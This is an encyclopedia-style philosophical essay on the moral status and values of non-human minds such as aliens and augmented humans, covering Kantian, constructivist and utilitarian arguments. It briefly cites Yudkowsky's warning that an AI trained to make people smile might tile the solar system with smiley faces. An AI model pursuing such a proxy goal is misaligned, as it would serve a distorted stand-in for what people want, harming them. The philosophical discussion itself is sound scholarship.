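# The moral status and values of non-human intelligences: extraterrestrials, augmented humans and the case for common goals

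## Two questions about other kinds of minds

Moral philosophers have long asked how people should treat intelligent beings that are not human, and whether such beings would recognise the same good and evil that people do. These beings are mostly hypothetical. They include extraterrestrials and augmented humans (humans or their descendants with mental capacities far beyond the present range). Asla (2017), in *Xenophilosophy and the Knowledge of Ourselves*, counts Epicurus, William of Ockham and Immanuel Kant among the thinkers who reasoned about extraterrestrials. The subject has moved closer to science since astronomers confirmed that Earth-sized planets orbit in the habitable zones of other stars and biologists found microbes that survive extreme heat, dryness and radiation.

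Research on non-human intelligences raises two questions. The first is about moral status: how much does a non-human intelligence count morally for its own sake, and what makes it count? The second is about values: do its aims give us any reason to promote them, and do ours give it any reason to respect them? Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, separates these questions in Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism*. He writes that before people act in any situation that involves life, they must assess the moral status of the organisms. For intelligent aliens, he also asks, "What about their ethics?" Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make a similar distinction for artificial minds. Developers may build a system that threatens people, and they may also mistreat a system that merits moral consideration, even if they have made it harmless.

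### The agents concerned

The theologian Peters, in *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI*, sorts extraterrestrial intelligences (ETI) by rational intelligence into inferiors, peers and superiors. His model for inferiors is animals, which people eat and experiment on but also protect and love. He concludes that concern for inferiors' welfare should outweigh exploitation without wholly excluding it. The Golden Rule would apply to peers, and humans would owe them the same dignity they owe one another. Superiors are harder to reason about, because people have only human intelligence with which to imagine something beyond it.

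Peters also classifies civilizations by attitude, as hostile, neutrally peaceful or "salvific", which means willing to save humanity from its self-destructive habits. He treats inferior beings only as peaceful because he assumes Earth's weapons would keep them so. Peers may be hostile or peaceful, and superiors may be any of the three. He calls the hope of wise rescuers a myth because no evidence supports it.

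Peters uses intelligence as his measure because other writers on the subject do, but he knows it is a doubtful one for moral purposes. He grants that one could rank civilizations by how loving they are. He also sees that if dignity depends on intelligence, humans ruled by a more intelligent species could not appeal to equality when they demanded their freedom.

Augmented humans would have modified human minds. Parents might choose or edit a child's genes before birth. Adults might take drugs that improve memory or attention, or accept implants that connect the brain to computers. The most extreme change would be brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. We cannot assume that an extraterrestrial would have human values, but an augmented human would start with them, though it might not keep them.

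Nobody has found an extraterrestrial intelligence, and no radically augmented human exists. Asla sees no rational grounds so far for deciding whether there is life elsewhere, let alone intelligent life. Claims about such minds therefore rest on indirect evidence from human history, animal behaviour, evolutionary theory and thought experiments. Kant's own record shows why these claims need caution. In 1755 he argued that the inhabitants of planets farther from the sun are made of finer matter and are less ruled by their passions. He placed humans in the middle of a moral scale, between beings too wise to sin and beings too dull to answer for their actions. By 1798 he was more careful, and wrote that nobody could state the character of the human species without a second rational species to compare it with.

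### What makes a being count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that an entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Torturing a dog does something bad to the dog itself, whereas slashing a painting may wrong the owner but not the painting. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, think a being has moral status if its welfare must be counted in that total. Other philosophers think moral status gives us reasons to treat a being in certain ways even when doing otherwise would increase total welfare. On their view, it is usually wrong to kill one person to save several.

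A *moral patient* is a being, such as a newborn baby, to whom others can owe something, whether or not it can act morally itself. A *moral agent* can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does, as most human adults can. In philosophy, a *person* has the rational and self-governing capacities that most theories link to full moral status, so an extraterrestrial who weighed reasons and made plans would be a person without being human. Calling this status "full" leaves open whether any being could have a higher one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* makes clear, and some philosophers have proposed that "post-persons" would. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain.

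Theories disagree about which of these features gives a being moral status. Kant based dignity on the capacity to set ends by reasoning. Other theories start from sentience but reach different conclusions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* contrasts theories that give animals equal consideration with theories that accept a direct duty not to harm sentient animals but put human interests first in a conflict. Other philosophers hold that desires and preferences may be enough, even without consciousness. The researcher Carl Shulman pursues this idea in the interview on which *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* is based.

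Adult humans usually have all of these features, so the choice of which one grounds moral status seldom affects how adults treat one another. The choice could matter a great deal for other minds. A species that reasoned well but had no feelings would have full moral status on Kant's view, and perhaps none on a view that requires sentience.

Having a stronger reason to help one being than another does not show that it has higher moral status. Some philosophers think an adult human loses much more by dying than a rabbit does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could justify saving the human first even if both had the same status. Similarly, an extraterrestrial with ten thousand years left to live might lose more by dying than a human would, even if the two had the same status.

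According to the same entry, reasons that come from moral status are also impartial, meaning that they apply to every moral agent, including an "intelligent Martian". If a human child has full moral status, a Martian has a strong reason not to kill her. A definition can easily include this claim, but showing that the Martian has this reason, whatever it cares about, requires an answer to the question about values.

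### Whether one species' values bind another

Asla illustrates the difficulty with a case that the philosopher Joel Kupperman imagined in 1991. The Throgs, aliens no more intelligent than humans but better armed, conquer Earth. After a peaceful period, they discover that they enjoy flaying randomly chosen humans alive. Philosophers try to convince them that this is wrong. The Throgs listen, but they recognise only duties that arise from the general conditions of Throg life or from agreements between peers. Humans do not share Throg nature, and the Throgs do not regard them as peers, so the most humans can hope for is something like the pity that some people feel for animals.

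Asla thinks an argument against the Throgs needs four premises: morality is objective, persons have intrinsic value, that value outweighs the mere pleasure of other persons, and humans are persons. A Throg might readily grant that humans are persons, which is a question of moral status, but Throg philosophy rules out the premise that morality is objective.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, flaying a human for fun is wrong even if every Throg approves and no human is left to object. The realist philosopher David Enoch, whom Asla follows, observes that "slavery is wrong" resembles "mammals are vertebrates" more than "I do not like beans". This is evidence about how humans use moral language, but weaker evidence about what that language refers to. *Anti-realism* denies that such independent truths exist.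 An anti-realist may condemn the Throgs just as fiercely, but will explain the condemnation by human attitudes or standards, which the Throgs may lack.

*Constructivism* holds that moral truths depend on what follows from the point of view of agents who value things. A constructivist might argue that anyone who pursues goals must value the capacity to choose them, and must therefore respect that capacity in others. If this duty follows from valuing anything at all, it binds the Throgs too. But if what follows depends on which things an agent values, the Throgs may have their own moral truths.

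Even a realist cannot guarantee that the Throgs would stop. Kupperman distinguishes "objective" from "compulsory", and Asla agrees that a free agent can recognize a good reason and still act against it, as humans often do.

Some writers focus on an agent's *extrapolated volition*, which is what it would want if it knew more, thought faster and had reflected to the end, rather than on what it wants now. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is for box B, even though he decided on box A. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he wants to protect other people, when he actually hates Steve. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This extrapolation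 changes Fred's character as well as correcting his beliefs, so the result depends on which changes count as improvements.

### How the answers come apart

A being's moral status and the appeal of its values can vary separately. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | We could endorse its aims | We could not endorse its aims |
|---|---|---|
| **It counts for its own sake** | Peaceful extraterrestrials who feel pain, make plans and keep the Golden Rule | Aliens who love their children and hold that eating them is good |
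| **It does not count for its own sake** | An unfeeling machine that carries out what humanity would want on reflection | An unfeeling machine that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces |

The child-eating aliens come from *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the first part of Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide*. Their ancestors farmed crystal but could not feed all of their young, so the tribes killed most of them and punished any parent who showed mercy. Honour and friendship grew out of the same emotions. By the time a human ship meets them, the aliens have the technology to limit births but choose not to use it. The children can talk, and they scream as the adults eat them. The aliens' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". Yudkowsky wrote the novella partly to illustrate points in naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain morality without appeal to anything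 outside the natural world.

These aliens think, love and suffer, so both the adults and the children have moral status on nearly any theory. But respecting a being doesn't require supporting its projects. The adults' devotion to the practice gives humans no evident reason to help with it, and the children's suffering gives humans a reason to stop it.

Both machines come from Yudkowsky, who warns that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up producing smiley faces instead of happy people. The table adds the assumption that the machines feel nothing, and their place in the bottom row depends on it. If desires suffice for moral status without consciousness, and the smiley-face machine has desires, it moves up beside the child-eating aliens, as a being that has moral status but whose aims nobody else has reason to share. The machine in the other column shows why something can be a moral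 patient without being a good successor (a civilization to which it would be good to leave the future), or the reverse.

### Three ways to justify a common goal system

A common goal system is a set of goals, or a rule for combining goals, that very different minds each have reason to accept. Its defenders can justify it by discovery, reflection or compromise.

A justification by discovery compares morality with arithmetic. Two species may write numbers differently, but both will find that seven is prime, and on this view both can find that cruelty is wrong. Realists can argue this way, as can constructivists who think the same conclusions follow from any agent's standpoint. If the view is right, at least one side in the story of the child-eating aliens has made a mistake. An officer in the story asks whether the crew could convince the aliens that they were wrong, and a colleague doubts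 it works like that. A defender of discovery has to explain what argument or observation would reveal the mistake to a mind with no human sympathies.

Reflection could bring different minds to the same values even if there is no independent moral truth. Shared pressures might be enough, if every species that builds a civilization has had to learn to cooperate. Reflection could also be a way of discovering moral truth. An essay in Forethought's newsletter notes that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what people would want if they were ideally reflective. Extrapolated volition is the best-known tool for thinking about this route, but Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal offers little support for agreement between species. He wrote about humankind, and allowed that even human wishes might diverge. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise covers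 only what most existing humans would want after extrapolation. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge, and adds that Yudkowsky considered the text obsolete almost immediately.

Where wishes do conflict, Yudkowsky's proposal weighs them, so a strong and clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. A mind on the losing side would need some further reason to accept this rule. The results of long reflection may also make no sense to the people who began it. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. He would take this as grounds for protecting existing cheesecakes, but would want much better evidence before anyone filled their lives with them.

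Parties with different values can compromise without agreeing about what is good. In a moral trade, they make an exchange that gives each more of what it values. The Forethought essay gives a large-scale example in which current human values would govern the region of space around us, while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. Such a deal can appeal to both sides even if each thinks the other's goals are pointless. But a stronger party may have little reason to bargain with a weaker one. The Throgs, for example, make agreements only with peers and have little to gain from the people they have conquered. Beings that cannot bargain, such as infants, animals and many inferior extraterrestrials, are protected only if one of the bargaining parties cares about them.

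The main positions on other kinds of minds combine these ideas differently. Kantians hold that reason gives every agent the same moral law, whatever its body or planet. Utilitarians and others who start from sentience hold that equal feelings count equally wherever they occur. Defenders of partiality answer that humans may favour humanity, even over beings with the same capacities. Another view uses "good" to refer to what human values pick out, so the child-eating aliens are pursuing something other than the good. Theorists of contract and cooperation look for rules and bargains that species could keep after meeting, without sharing goals. Others argue that civilizations too far apart to meet could have reason to follow the same norms.

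## The view that reason gives every agent the same moral law

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argues that moral laws bind all rational beings. On this view, the Throgs who flay humans for pleasure break a law that binds them as well as their victims. Kant starts from what people ordinarily mean by duty. A moral law must hold with absolute necessity, so "you ought not to lie" must bind other rational beings as well as humans. Nobody could derive such a law from facts about human nature, which hold only for humans, so he concludes that it must come from reason alone.

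This law is the categorical imperative, which requires an agent to act only on principles that it could will as universal laws. Kant also gave it a second wording, the Formula of Humanity, under which an agent must always treat humanity as an end, and never merely as a means. This formula covers rational extraterrestrials too because, as the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains in *Fellow Creatures*, Kant uses "humanity" to mean our rational nature.

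The argument so far shows only what a moral law would have to be like. Kant says that no one can deny that the law applies to all rational beings without doubting that the concept of morality has any truth, and he leaves the defence of morality itself to the last part of the book. A Throg could agree that a moral law would bind it if there were one, but deny that there is one. Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth later tried to answer this objection by arguing that anything that acts has already accepted the law, or something close to it.

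### Kant's extraterrestrials

Kant had been interested in other rational beings for decades. His *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755) ranks the inhabitants of the planets using a physical theory of thought, in which a mind depends on the fibres and fluids of its body. Because the sun's heat weakens with distance, Kant reasoned, bodies on Jupiter must be made of lighter matter for so little heat to move them, and lighter matter allows quicker and clearer thinking. He cited Jupiter's ten-hour rotation as support, because five hours of daylight would be useless to creatures as slow as humans. He also placed the planets' inhabitants on a moral scale, with only Earth and perhaps Mars in the middle, but he presented this scale as a digression into fantasy.

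The physics is wrong, but Kant's later theory has a place for each kind of being on the scale. A *holy will* always wants what reason requires, as the wisest planetary inhabitants might. Kant holds that such a will falls under the same law as ours, but the word "ought" does not apply to it because nothing in it opposes the law. Humans experience the law as a command because their inclinations often oppose it. Beings too dull to govern themselves by reason would not be moral agents.

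A later example shows how one law could produce different duties. In his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant imagined rational beings on another planet who can think only aloud, whether they are alone or in company. Cohen (2008), in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, calls them "sincere aliens". An alien who planned to deceive a neighbour would announce the plan, so the command not to lie would still be valid but would forbid almost nothing the aliens could do. They would earn no moral credit for their honesty, which Cohen describes as amoral because it comes from how they are made and not from any choice.

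Other duties would become harder. Humans keep the peace partly by saying less than they think, and Cohen argues that Kant can approve of this because a duty to tell the truth is not a duty to tell the whole truth. The aliens cannot withhold their thoughts. Kant thought that unless they were as pure as angels, they could not live together in peace or respect one another. Cohen suggests that their etiquette might eventually change so that nobody would think it rude to call a person ugly. One could add that if the law requires respect for others, humans can often comply by staying silent, while these aliens would have to discipline their thoughts or learn to forgive remarks that no one could have held back.

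Kant allows for this variety by comparing morals with mathematics. Pure moral principles, like pure mathematics, do not depend on human nature, but applying them to human beings requires knowing what human beings are like. Two species could therefore share the basic principle but reach different verdicts about candour or privacy, and both could be right about their own case. Greenberg (2011), answering a reader's question on the AskPhilosophers website, infers that if Kant is right, no rational species could differ from the others in its moral judgments. That seems true of the basic principle but not of its applications.

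### Korsgaard's argument from acting on reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value rational nature. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. She thinks they answer by consulting a *practical identity*, a description under which they value themselves, such as parent, citizen or scientist. A man has a reason to buy a toy that will please a certain child because he is the child's father. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, finds more than one argument in the book. The version he prefers runs roughly as follows:

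1. To choose an act rationally, you must think it is the rational thing to do.
2. No act is rational in itself. Your practical identity makes it rational for you.
3. An identity can do this only if you see some value in it.
4. No particular identity is valuable as such. You can value it only because it gives you reasons and values to live by.
5. You must therefore think it important that your life contains reasons and values.
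6. You can think this only if you value leading a rationally structured life.
7. You can value such a life only if you value yourself as a rational agent.
8. You must therefore value yourself as a rational agent if you are to make any rational choice.

Realists reject the second step because they think some things, such as knowledge, may be worth pursuing whoever you are. Stern sets this dispute aside and concludes that the argument can work on its own terms. He is less persuaded by a version in which Korsgaard claims that people can always come to doubt their particular identities, so only their identity as human beings can finally support their reasons. A loving son may see no reason to doubt who he is when someone urges him to stop visiting his sick mother and become a ruthless trader, even though he knows that with a different upbringing he might not have been a loving son.

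Stern also considers a simpler argument that Korsgaard finds in Kant. If I think a piece of cake is worth eating because it is good for me, I must think that I matter. Stern points out that Satan could reason the same way and conclude that his devilish nature is valuable. The longer version may avoid this result because it concludes that rational agency is valuable, and Satan has that in common with everyone else.

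One objection is that we might have to regard ourselves as valuable without being so. Korsgaard replies that value, like colour, is visible only from the inside. We cannot find the value of humanity by studying humans from outside, just as we cannot see the colours another person sees by opening his skull. Her conclusion is therefore about how things must look to any being that chooses. If her conclusion holds, it applies to Throgs too, although their instruments could not detect this value.

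The most disputed step, which comes after the eighth, is from valuing one's own rational nature to valuing anyone else's. An agent can admit that your humanity gives you reasons, just as hers gives her reasons, and still not care about yours. Korsgaard answers by drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no one could have a language that only its speaker could understand. She thinks reasons are public in the same way. If a stranger you are tormenting asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you understand the question, and Korsgaard thinks you cannot simply carry on as before.

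According to Stern, critics have dismissed this step more brusquely than any other part of the argument. He cites the philosopher John Skorupski, who points out that an egoist's reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. Other people can understand them, and could even agree that each person should pursue only their own interests. This objection seems right, because a person can understand why something matters to someone else without having a reason to help them get it.

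### Gewirth's argument from what agents need

Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), starts from what agents need in order to act. He asks what each of them must claim from its own point of view if it is not to contradict itself:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, at least for me.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
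5. I must therefore claim a right to them. If I denied having this right, I would be accepting that others may take away what I must have.
6. My ground for claiming the right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. I must therefore grant the same right to every agent with purposes.

"Well-being" here means the basic conditions of successful action, such as life and health, and these could differ greatly between species. An extraterrestrial might need liquid methane where a human needs water. But none of the argument's premises is about human sympathies, so it would apply even to the child-eating aliens in Yudkowsky's story. Their children can talk and presumably have purposes, so by this argument the adults would contradict themselves by eating them.

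The fifth step is the weak one, because I may badly want other people to leave me free without thinking they have a duty to do so. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), objects that an agent need not lay down any rule about the matter, so declining to say "you must not interfere" is not the same as saying "you may". Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), argues that claiming a right makes sense only in a society with established rules about rights, which not every society has. Without the fifth step, it follows only that every agent must want its own freedom and well-being.

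### A mind that depends on no one

Suppose a single intelligence fills the ocean beneath the ice of a distant moon. It lives on heat from the sea floor and has never had parents, offspring or neighbours. For a million years it has composed patterns in the currents. Then a human crew drills through the ice. The intelligence could easily crush them, and they have nothing it wants.

Korsgaard's argument applies to the ocean mind if it can ask whether its desires are good reasons, but the mind may get stuck at the fourth step. Humans have many roles that sometimes conflict, as when a pacifist feels a duty to fight for her country. Such conflicts make it easier to see that no single role settles what they should do. The ocean mind has only ever been a composer, and like Stern's loving son it may find no reason to look beyond that identity. If it does, it will come to value itself as a rational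 agent.

It would then have to take the crew's reasons as reasons for itself, but its solitude is a problem for the argument from Wittgenstein. If that argument shows that no mind could reason without ever having shared a language, the ocean mind is not a rational agent and Korsgaard's argument does not apply to it. If it shows only that other minds could in principle understand the ocean mind's reasons, that mind could still learn the crew's language, understand their plea and crush them anyway. Korsgaard would say that anyone who really hears a plea already feels its force. That is plausible for humans, who evolved in groups and learned to speak from people who cared for them, but it is a guess about a mind with no such history.

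Gewirth's argument starts more easily, because the ocean mind has purposes and needs heat and undisturbed water to pursue them, even if nobody else supplies these things. Whether the argument goes further depends on how the mind regards the drilling. If it sees the drill as it sees an earthquake, as something to stop but not as a wrong that someone has done, it has claimed no right and need not grant one in return. But if it thinks that the crew *ought* to stop because the mind has work to finish, it has used a reason that the crew can use too, since they also have work to finish. The argument is therefore stronger against minds that accuse others of wrongdoing, which a creature that has always lived alone may never have needed to do.

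### Agents and "shmagents"

Philosophers often class both arguments as *constitutivism*, the view that some norms follow from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) attacks this approach by imagining a *shmagent*, a being much like an agent but without the aims that constitutivists say every agent must have. If we tell it that it must value its rational nature to count as an agent, it can ask why it should be an agent rather than a shmagent. Enoch compares agency with chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of what playing chess is, but that gives nobody a reason to play. In "Universality and the Reflective Self" (1996), Nagel had similarly asked Korsgaard why the reflective self must decide anything when it could merely observe what the rest of the person believes and does.

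David Velleman replies in *How We Get Along* (2009) that anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. Luca Ferrero argues in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009) that the comparison with chess fails. A chess player can leave the game and decide, as an agent, whether to play again. But someone who steps back to consider whether to be an agent is still deliberating, and so still acting as an agent.

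Enoch replied in a later paper that being unable to leave a game does not give the player a reason to care about winning it. Matthew Silverstein thinks both sides had overestimated the objection ("The Shmagency Question", 2015). If constitutivists are right about what reasons are, then whether we have reason to be agents depends on what the aims of agency support. Enoch seems to want another kind of reason, but on their theory no such reasons exist.

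These replies work fairly well against a human sceptic, who is deliberating when she raises the question, but they help much less with extraterrestrials. A real shmagent need not ask Enoch's question. It could build ships, avoid obstacles and carry out long plans without caring whether its conduct counted as action. The replies would then show that it was making no mistake about reasons, even if it harmed humans. A Kantian can insist that such a being is not an agent, but then the claim that reason gives every agent the same law covers fewer of the minds we might meet. A theory that requires less of agents covers more minds, but it also makes a moral law harder to derive from agency. Velleman, for example, thinks the basic aim of agents is to make sense of themselves, and he claims only that this aim favours morality, without guaranteeing it.

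### Street's ideally coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) raises a different difficulty, with examples that are unquestionably agents. She discusses *ideally coherent eccentrics*, imaginary people whose values are bizarre or appalling but who make no error of fact or logic. One, from Derek Parfit, cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Another, from Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer. His goals are consistent, he reasons perfectly about how to reach them, and further reflection would not change them.

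Many philosophers think such people must be missing a reason they really have. Street argues that this reaction weakens once we imagine in detail a mind that could hold these values consistently, which would be very unlike ours. Her constructivism ties an agent's reasons to whatever it already values, so on her view Caligula has no reason to stop, although we have every reason to stop him.

Street also rejects Korsgaard's argument from particular identities to the value of humanity, in which people step back from each of their roles and ask why it matters. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Street replies that we can question any one value by relying on others, but if we set them all aside at once, we have no standard left for answering the question. On this view, humanity is one more thing that a person may or may not value.

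A Kantian can object that Street assumes Caligula is coherent. If Korsgaard's argument works, Caligula values rational nature whenever he chooses a victim, and torturing people contradicts that value. The objection is fair, but it depends on the step from valuing his own rational nature to valuing other people's, which critics find the least convincing part of the argument. Without a better defense of that step, a Caligula who values only his own agency seems consistent. So do the adult child-eaters, who could value their own power of choice and still refuse to respect the choices of their young.

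A weaker kind of agreement could survive these objections. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard considers alien scientists, an example she borrows from Williams. She argues that because they investigate the world, they must have asked what they ought to believe, and concludes that they would share our most general concepts, such as "good" and "right". She treats these concepts as names for problems that every reflective being faces. The aliens might not share more specific concepts, such as sin or dishonour, because these are solutions that suit particular ways of life. What Korsgaard calls a kind of convergence would let humans and aliens recognise each other's ethics as ethics, but it would not give them a common goal.

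### Reason without feeling, and feeling without reason

Neither Korsgaard's nor Gewirth's list of premises mentions pleasure or pain, so an unfeeling intelligence that set ends and acted on reasons would have both full moral status and duties to others. Kant defines inclination as the dependence of desire on sensation and says it always shows a need. A being without sensations would have no inclinations, so there would be little point in trying to comfort it or make it happy, but it would still be wrong to deceive it or force it to serve our purposes. Since no inclination would tempt it away from the moral law, it might be closer to a holy will than to a human.

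Kant's own view gives much lower moral status to beings that can feel but cannot reason. He held that they have value only as means, and that people should avoid cruelty to animals mainly because it makes people more callous towards each other. On this view, an extraterrestrial herd animal that suffered intensely but could not reason would have no claim of its own on anybody.

Korsgaard tries to change this result from within Kant's theory. She separates two roles that Kant runs together, making moral laws and being protected by them. Only rational beings can make moral laws, but it doesn't follow that the laws protect only rational beings. She argues that when people value themselves, they value goods such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, and that much of this matters to them because they are animals, for whom things can go well or badly. When they treat these goods as worth pursuing,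 they do so on behalf of a creature that has a good of its own, and other animals are such creatures too. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, we express the value that we necessarily place on ourselves.

If this extension works, a rational extraterrestrial that feels pain and hunger has to respect the same feelings in humans, in cattle and in the animals of its own planet. But the extension has the same gap as the original argument. An agent must move from valuing its own good to valuing another creature's good, and an egoist can refuse that step for animals as well as for people. The extension is also weaker when applied to the unfeeling intelligence, which has no pain or hunger of its own to start from. That intelligence might accept every step of the argument for respecting other reasoners and still find no reason to care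 whether an animal suffers.

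## The view that feeling counts equally wherever it occurs

Utilitarians and others who base moral status on sentience reject Kant's low ranking of creatures that feel but cannot reason. They think an extraterrestrial herd animal's agony is as bad as the same agony in a human. On this view, the animal's species and planet make no difference, and its intelligence matters only if it changes what the animal feels.

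Henry Sidgwick gave the classic argument for this impartiality in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought careful reflection shows two principles to be self-evident. The first is that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good can be had in one case than the other. The second is that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at part of it. It follows that I should give your good as much weight as my own. Sidgwick argued separately that the ultimate good is desirable consciousness, roughly pleasure, and he thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being.

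Taking the point of view of the universe means judging without favouring one's own position, which a human and a Throg could both try to do. Sidgwick admitted that argument cannot force anyone to try, because an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness does not contradict himself. But if he says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he has to explain why the same happiness in someone else is not equally good. Gewirth's argument likewise cannot compel agents who claim no rights.

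### Equal consideration and equal treatment

Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* (1979) turns impartiality into the principle of equal consideration of interests, under which we should give similar interests the same weight in our decisions, whoever has them. Singer thinks a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things, so the principle covers mice but not stones.

Equal consideration often leads to unequal treatment. In one of Singer's examples, a rescuer with two doses of morphine finds two earthquake victims, one in agony from a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. Equal consideration favours giving both doses to the victim with the crushed leg rather than one to each, because even after a first dose she would gain more from the second than the other victim would. Differences between species can also justify unequal treatment. A slap that a horse barely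 notices would hurt a baby, and a lamp that humans find comfortable might cause agony to an extraterrestrial from a dark ocean.

Singer applied the principle to extraterrestrials in Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017). He asks his students whether scientists could permissibly kill and dissect E.T., the friendly alien of Steven Spielberg's 1982 film, for extremely interesting research. They all say no, which commits them to the view that moral protection is not limited to *Homo sapiens*. E.T. is a better test than a pig because humans have no history of eating his kind, and so no motive to decide that his suffering does not matter.

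A student might reply that E.T. deserves protection because he is intelligent. Singer answers that human infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities would fail a test of intelligence, and their interests surely count. He concludes that pain of the same intensity and duration is equally bad in any being.

The example of infants shows that a being can have moral status without much intelligence, but one could accept this and still give its pain less weight. Peters, in Counterbalance's *The Inferior ETI Slice*, would protect less intelligent extraterrestrials from suffering without granting them dignity. The philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses the claim that our reasons to prevent suffering vary in strength with the victim's moral status. To reject that claim, Singer needs the further premise that how bad a pain is depends only on the pain itself. This is hard to deny for a headache,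 which hurts no less when the sufferer is less intelligent.

### Pleasure as a goal for every mind

The view concerns how much beings count, but some philosophers think feeling could also lead them to common values, because any being that feels pleasure or pain learns directly that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If so, very different minds could discover the same goal without having a common culture, similar bodies or any sympathy for one another.

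Neil Sinhababu defends a version of this idea in "The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism". Hedonism here is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People disagree so much about morality that many of their moral beliefs must be false.
2. We should therefore distrust the ways in which people form moral beliefs, unless we have independent grounds for thinking that one of them is reliable.
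3. Introspection of our present experience is reliable. We use it to learn, for example, that the experience of lemon yellow is bright.
4. By introspecting on pleasure, we learn that it is good.
5. We therefore have good reason to believe that pleasure is good, and no comparable reason to believe this of anything else.

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette reaches a similar conclusion in *The Feeling of Value* (2016). She thinks people get their concepts of good and bad from how experiences such as joy and agony feel. On her account, badness is part of what agony is like, so the same experience would be bad in a human or a Throg.

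This would give defenders of discovery an observation they need, one that could show the child-eating aliens their mistake. The adults can suffer, so they already know what is bad about suffering, and they can hear their children scream. But hedonism would also count the Throgs' pleasure in flaying people. A hedonist can say that the victim's pain outweighs this pleasure, but would have to reconsider if enough Throgs enjoyed watching.

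The argument depends most on its fourth step, and a sceptic can describe the same experience differently. When I attend to a burn, I notice an unpleasant sensation and a powerful urge to make it stop. The sceptic thinks this is a fact about my motivation, which I mistake for a fact about value. Rawlette would answer that the badness is in the feeling itself and that nobody in agony has to infer it. More introspection seems unlikely to settle the dispute, since both sides agree about how the burn feels and disagree about whether that feeling is a fact about value or about motivation.

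The first step may also undermine the fourth. Philosophers disagree about whether all pleasure is good, and many deny that the pleasure a torturer takes in his work is good. If disagreement discredits other moral beliefs, Sinhababu has to explain why it does not discredit this one. He can say that the critics are reacting to the torturer's character rather than the pleasure, but they will reply that they have considered the pleasure itself and found it bad.

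An egoist can agree that agony feels bad but say that it feels bad *for the one who has it*. Rawlette answers that the badness belongs to the experience, regardless of whose it is. If she is right, she has closed the gap in Korsgaard's argument. An egoist is likely to reply that she has assumed the point in dispute.

### Minds with unfamiliar feelings

The introspective argument applies most easily to beings that feel both pleasure and pain, and some humans come close to lacking one of them. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with insensitivity to pain who also feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness but has plenty of pleasant experiences. A species like her would know from experience that joy is good, but would have to rely on other beings' testimony that agony is bad. A species that felt pain but no pleasure might see no better goal than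 ending all feeling.

Feelings with unfamiliar causes pose less difficulty. If some creature takes intense pleasure in the magnetic field of its planet, a hedonist can count the pleasure without knowing what it is like. But the hedonist needs a common scale for comparing feelings. Singer's principle gives equal weight to similar amounts of suffering, and we judge how much other humans are suffering by their injuries, facial expressions and cries, which are like our own. We could not assume that an extraterrestrial that thrashes about is in more pain than one that turns slightly blue. Mistakes about the scale would be more serious if some beings could feel far more than humans can.

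A being can also have feelings without having aims. McMahan describes hypothetical "unconnected individuals", which feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires, hopes or fears. Singer holds that a minute of their pain is as bad as a minute of equally intense pain in anyone else, even if it leads to no later dread or regret. But such a being could not accept a common goal system or any other goal, so it would be only a moral patient.

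### Vulcans

The opposite case, a mind with aims but no pleasure or pain, is the main challenge to the view that moral status requires sentience. Chalmers calls such a being a *philosophical Vulcan*, after the species in *Star Trek*, although those Vulcans do have emotions and mostly control them. A philosophical Vulcan consciously sees, thinks and acts, and may want to advance science or help its neighbours, but nothing it experiences feels good or bad.

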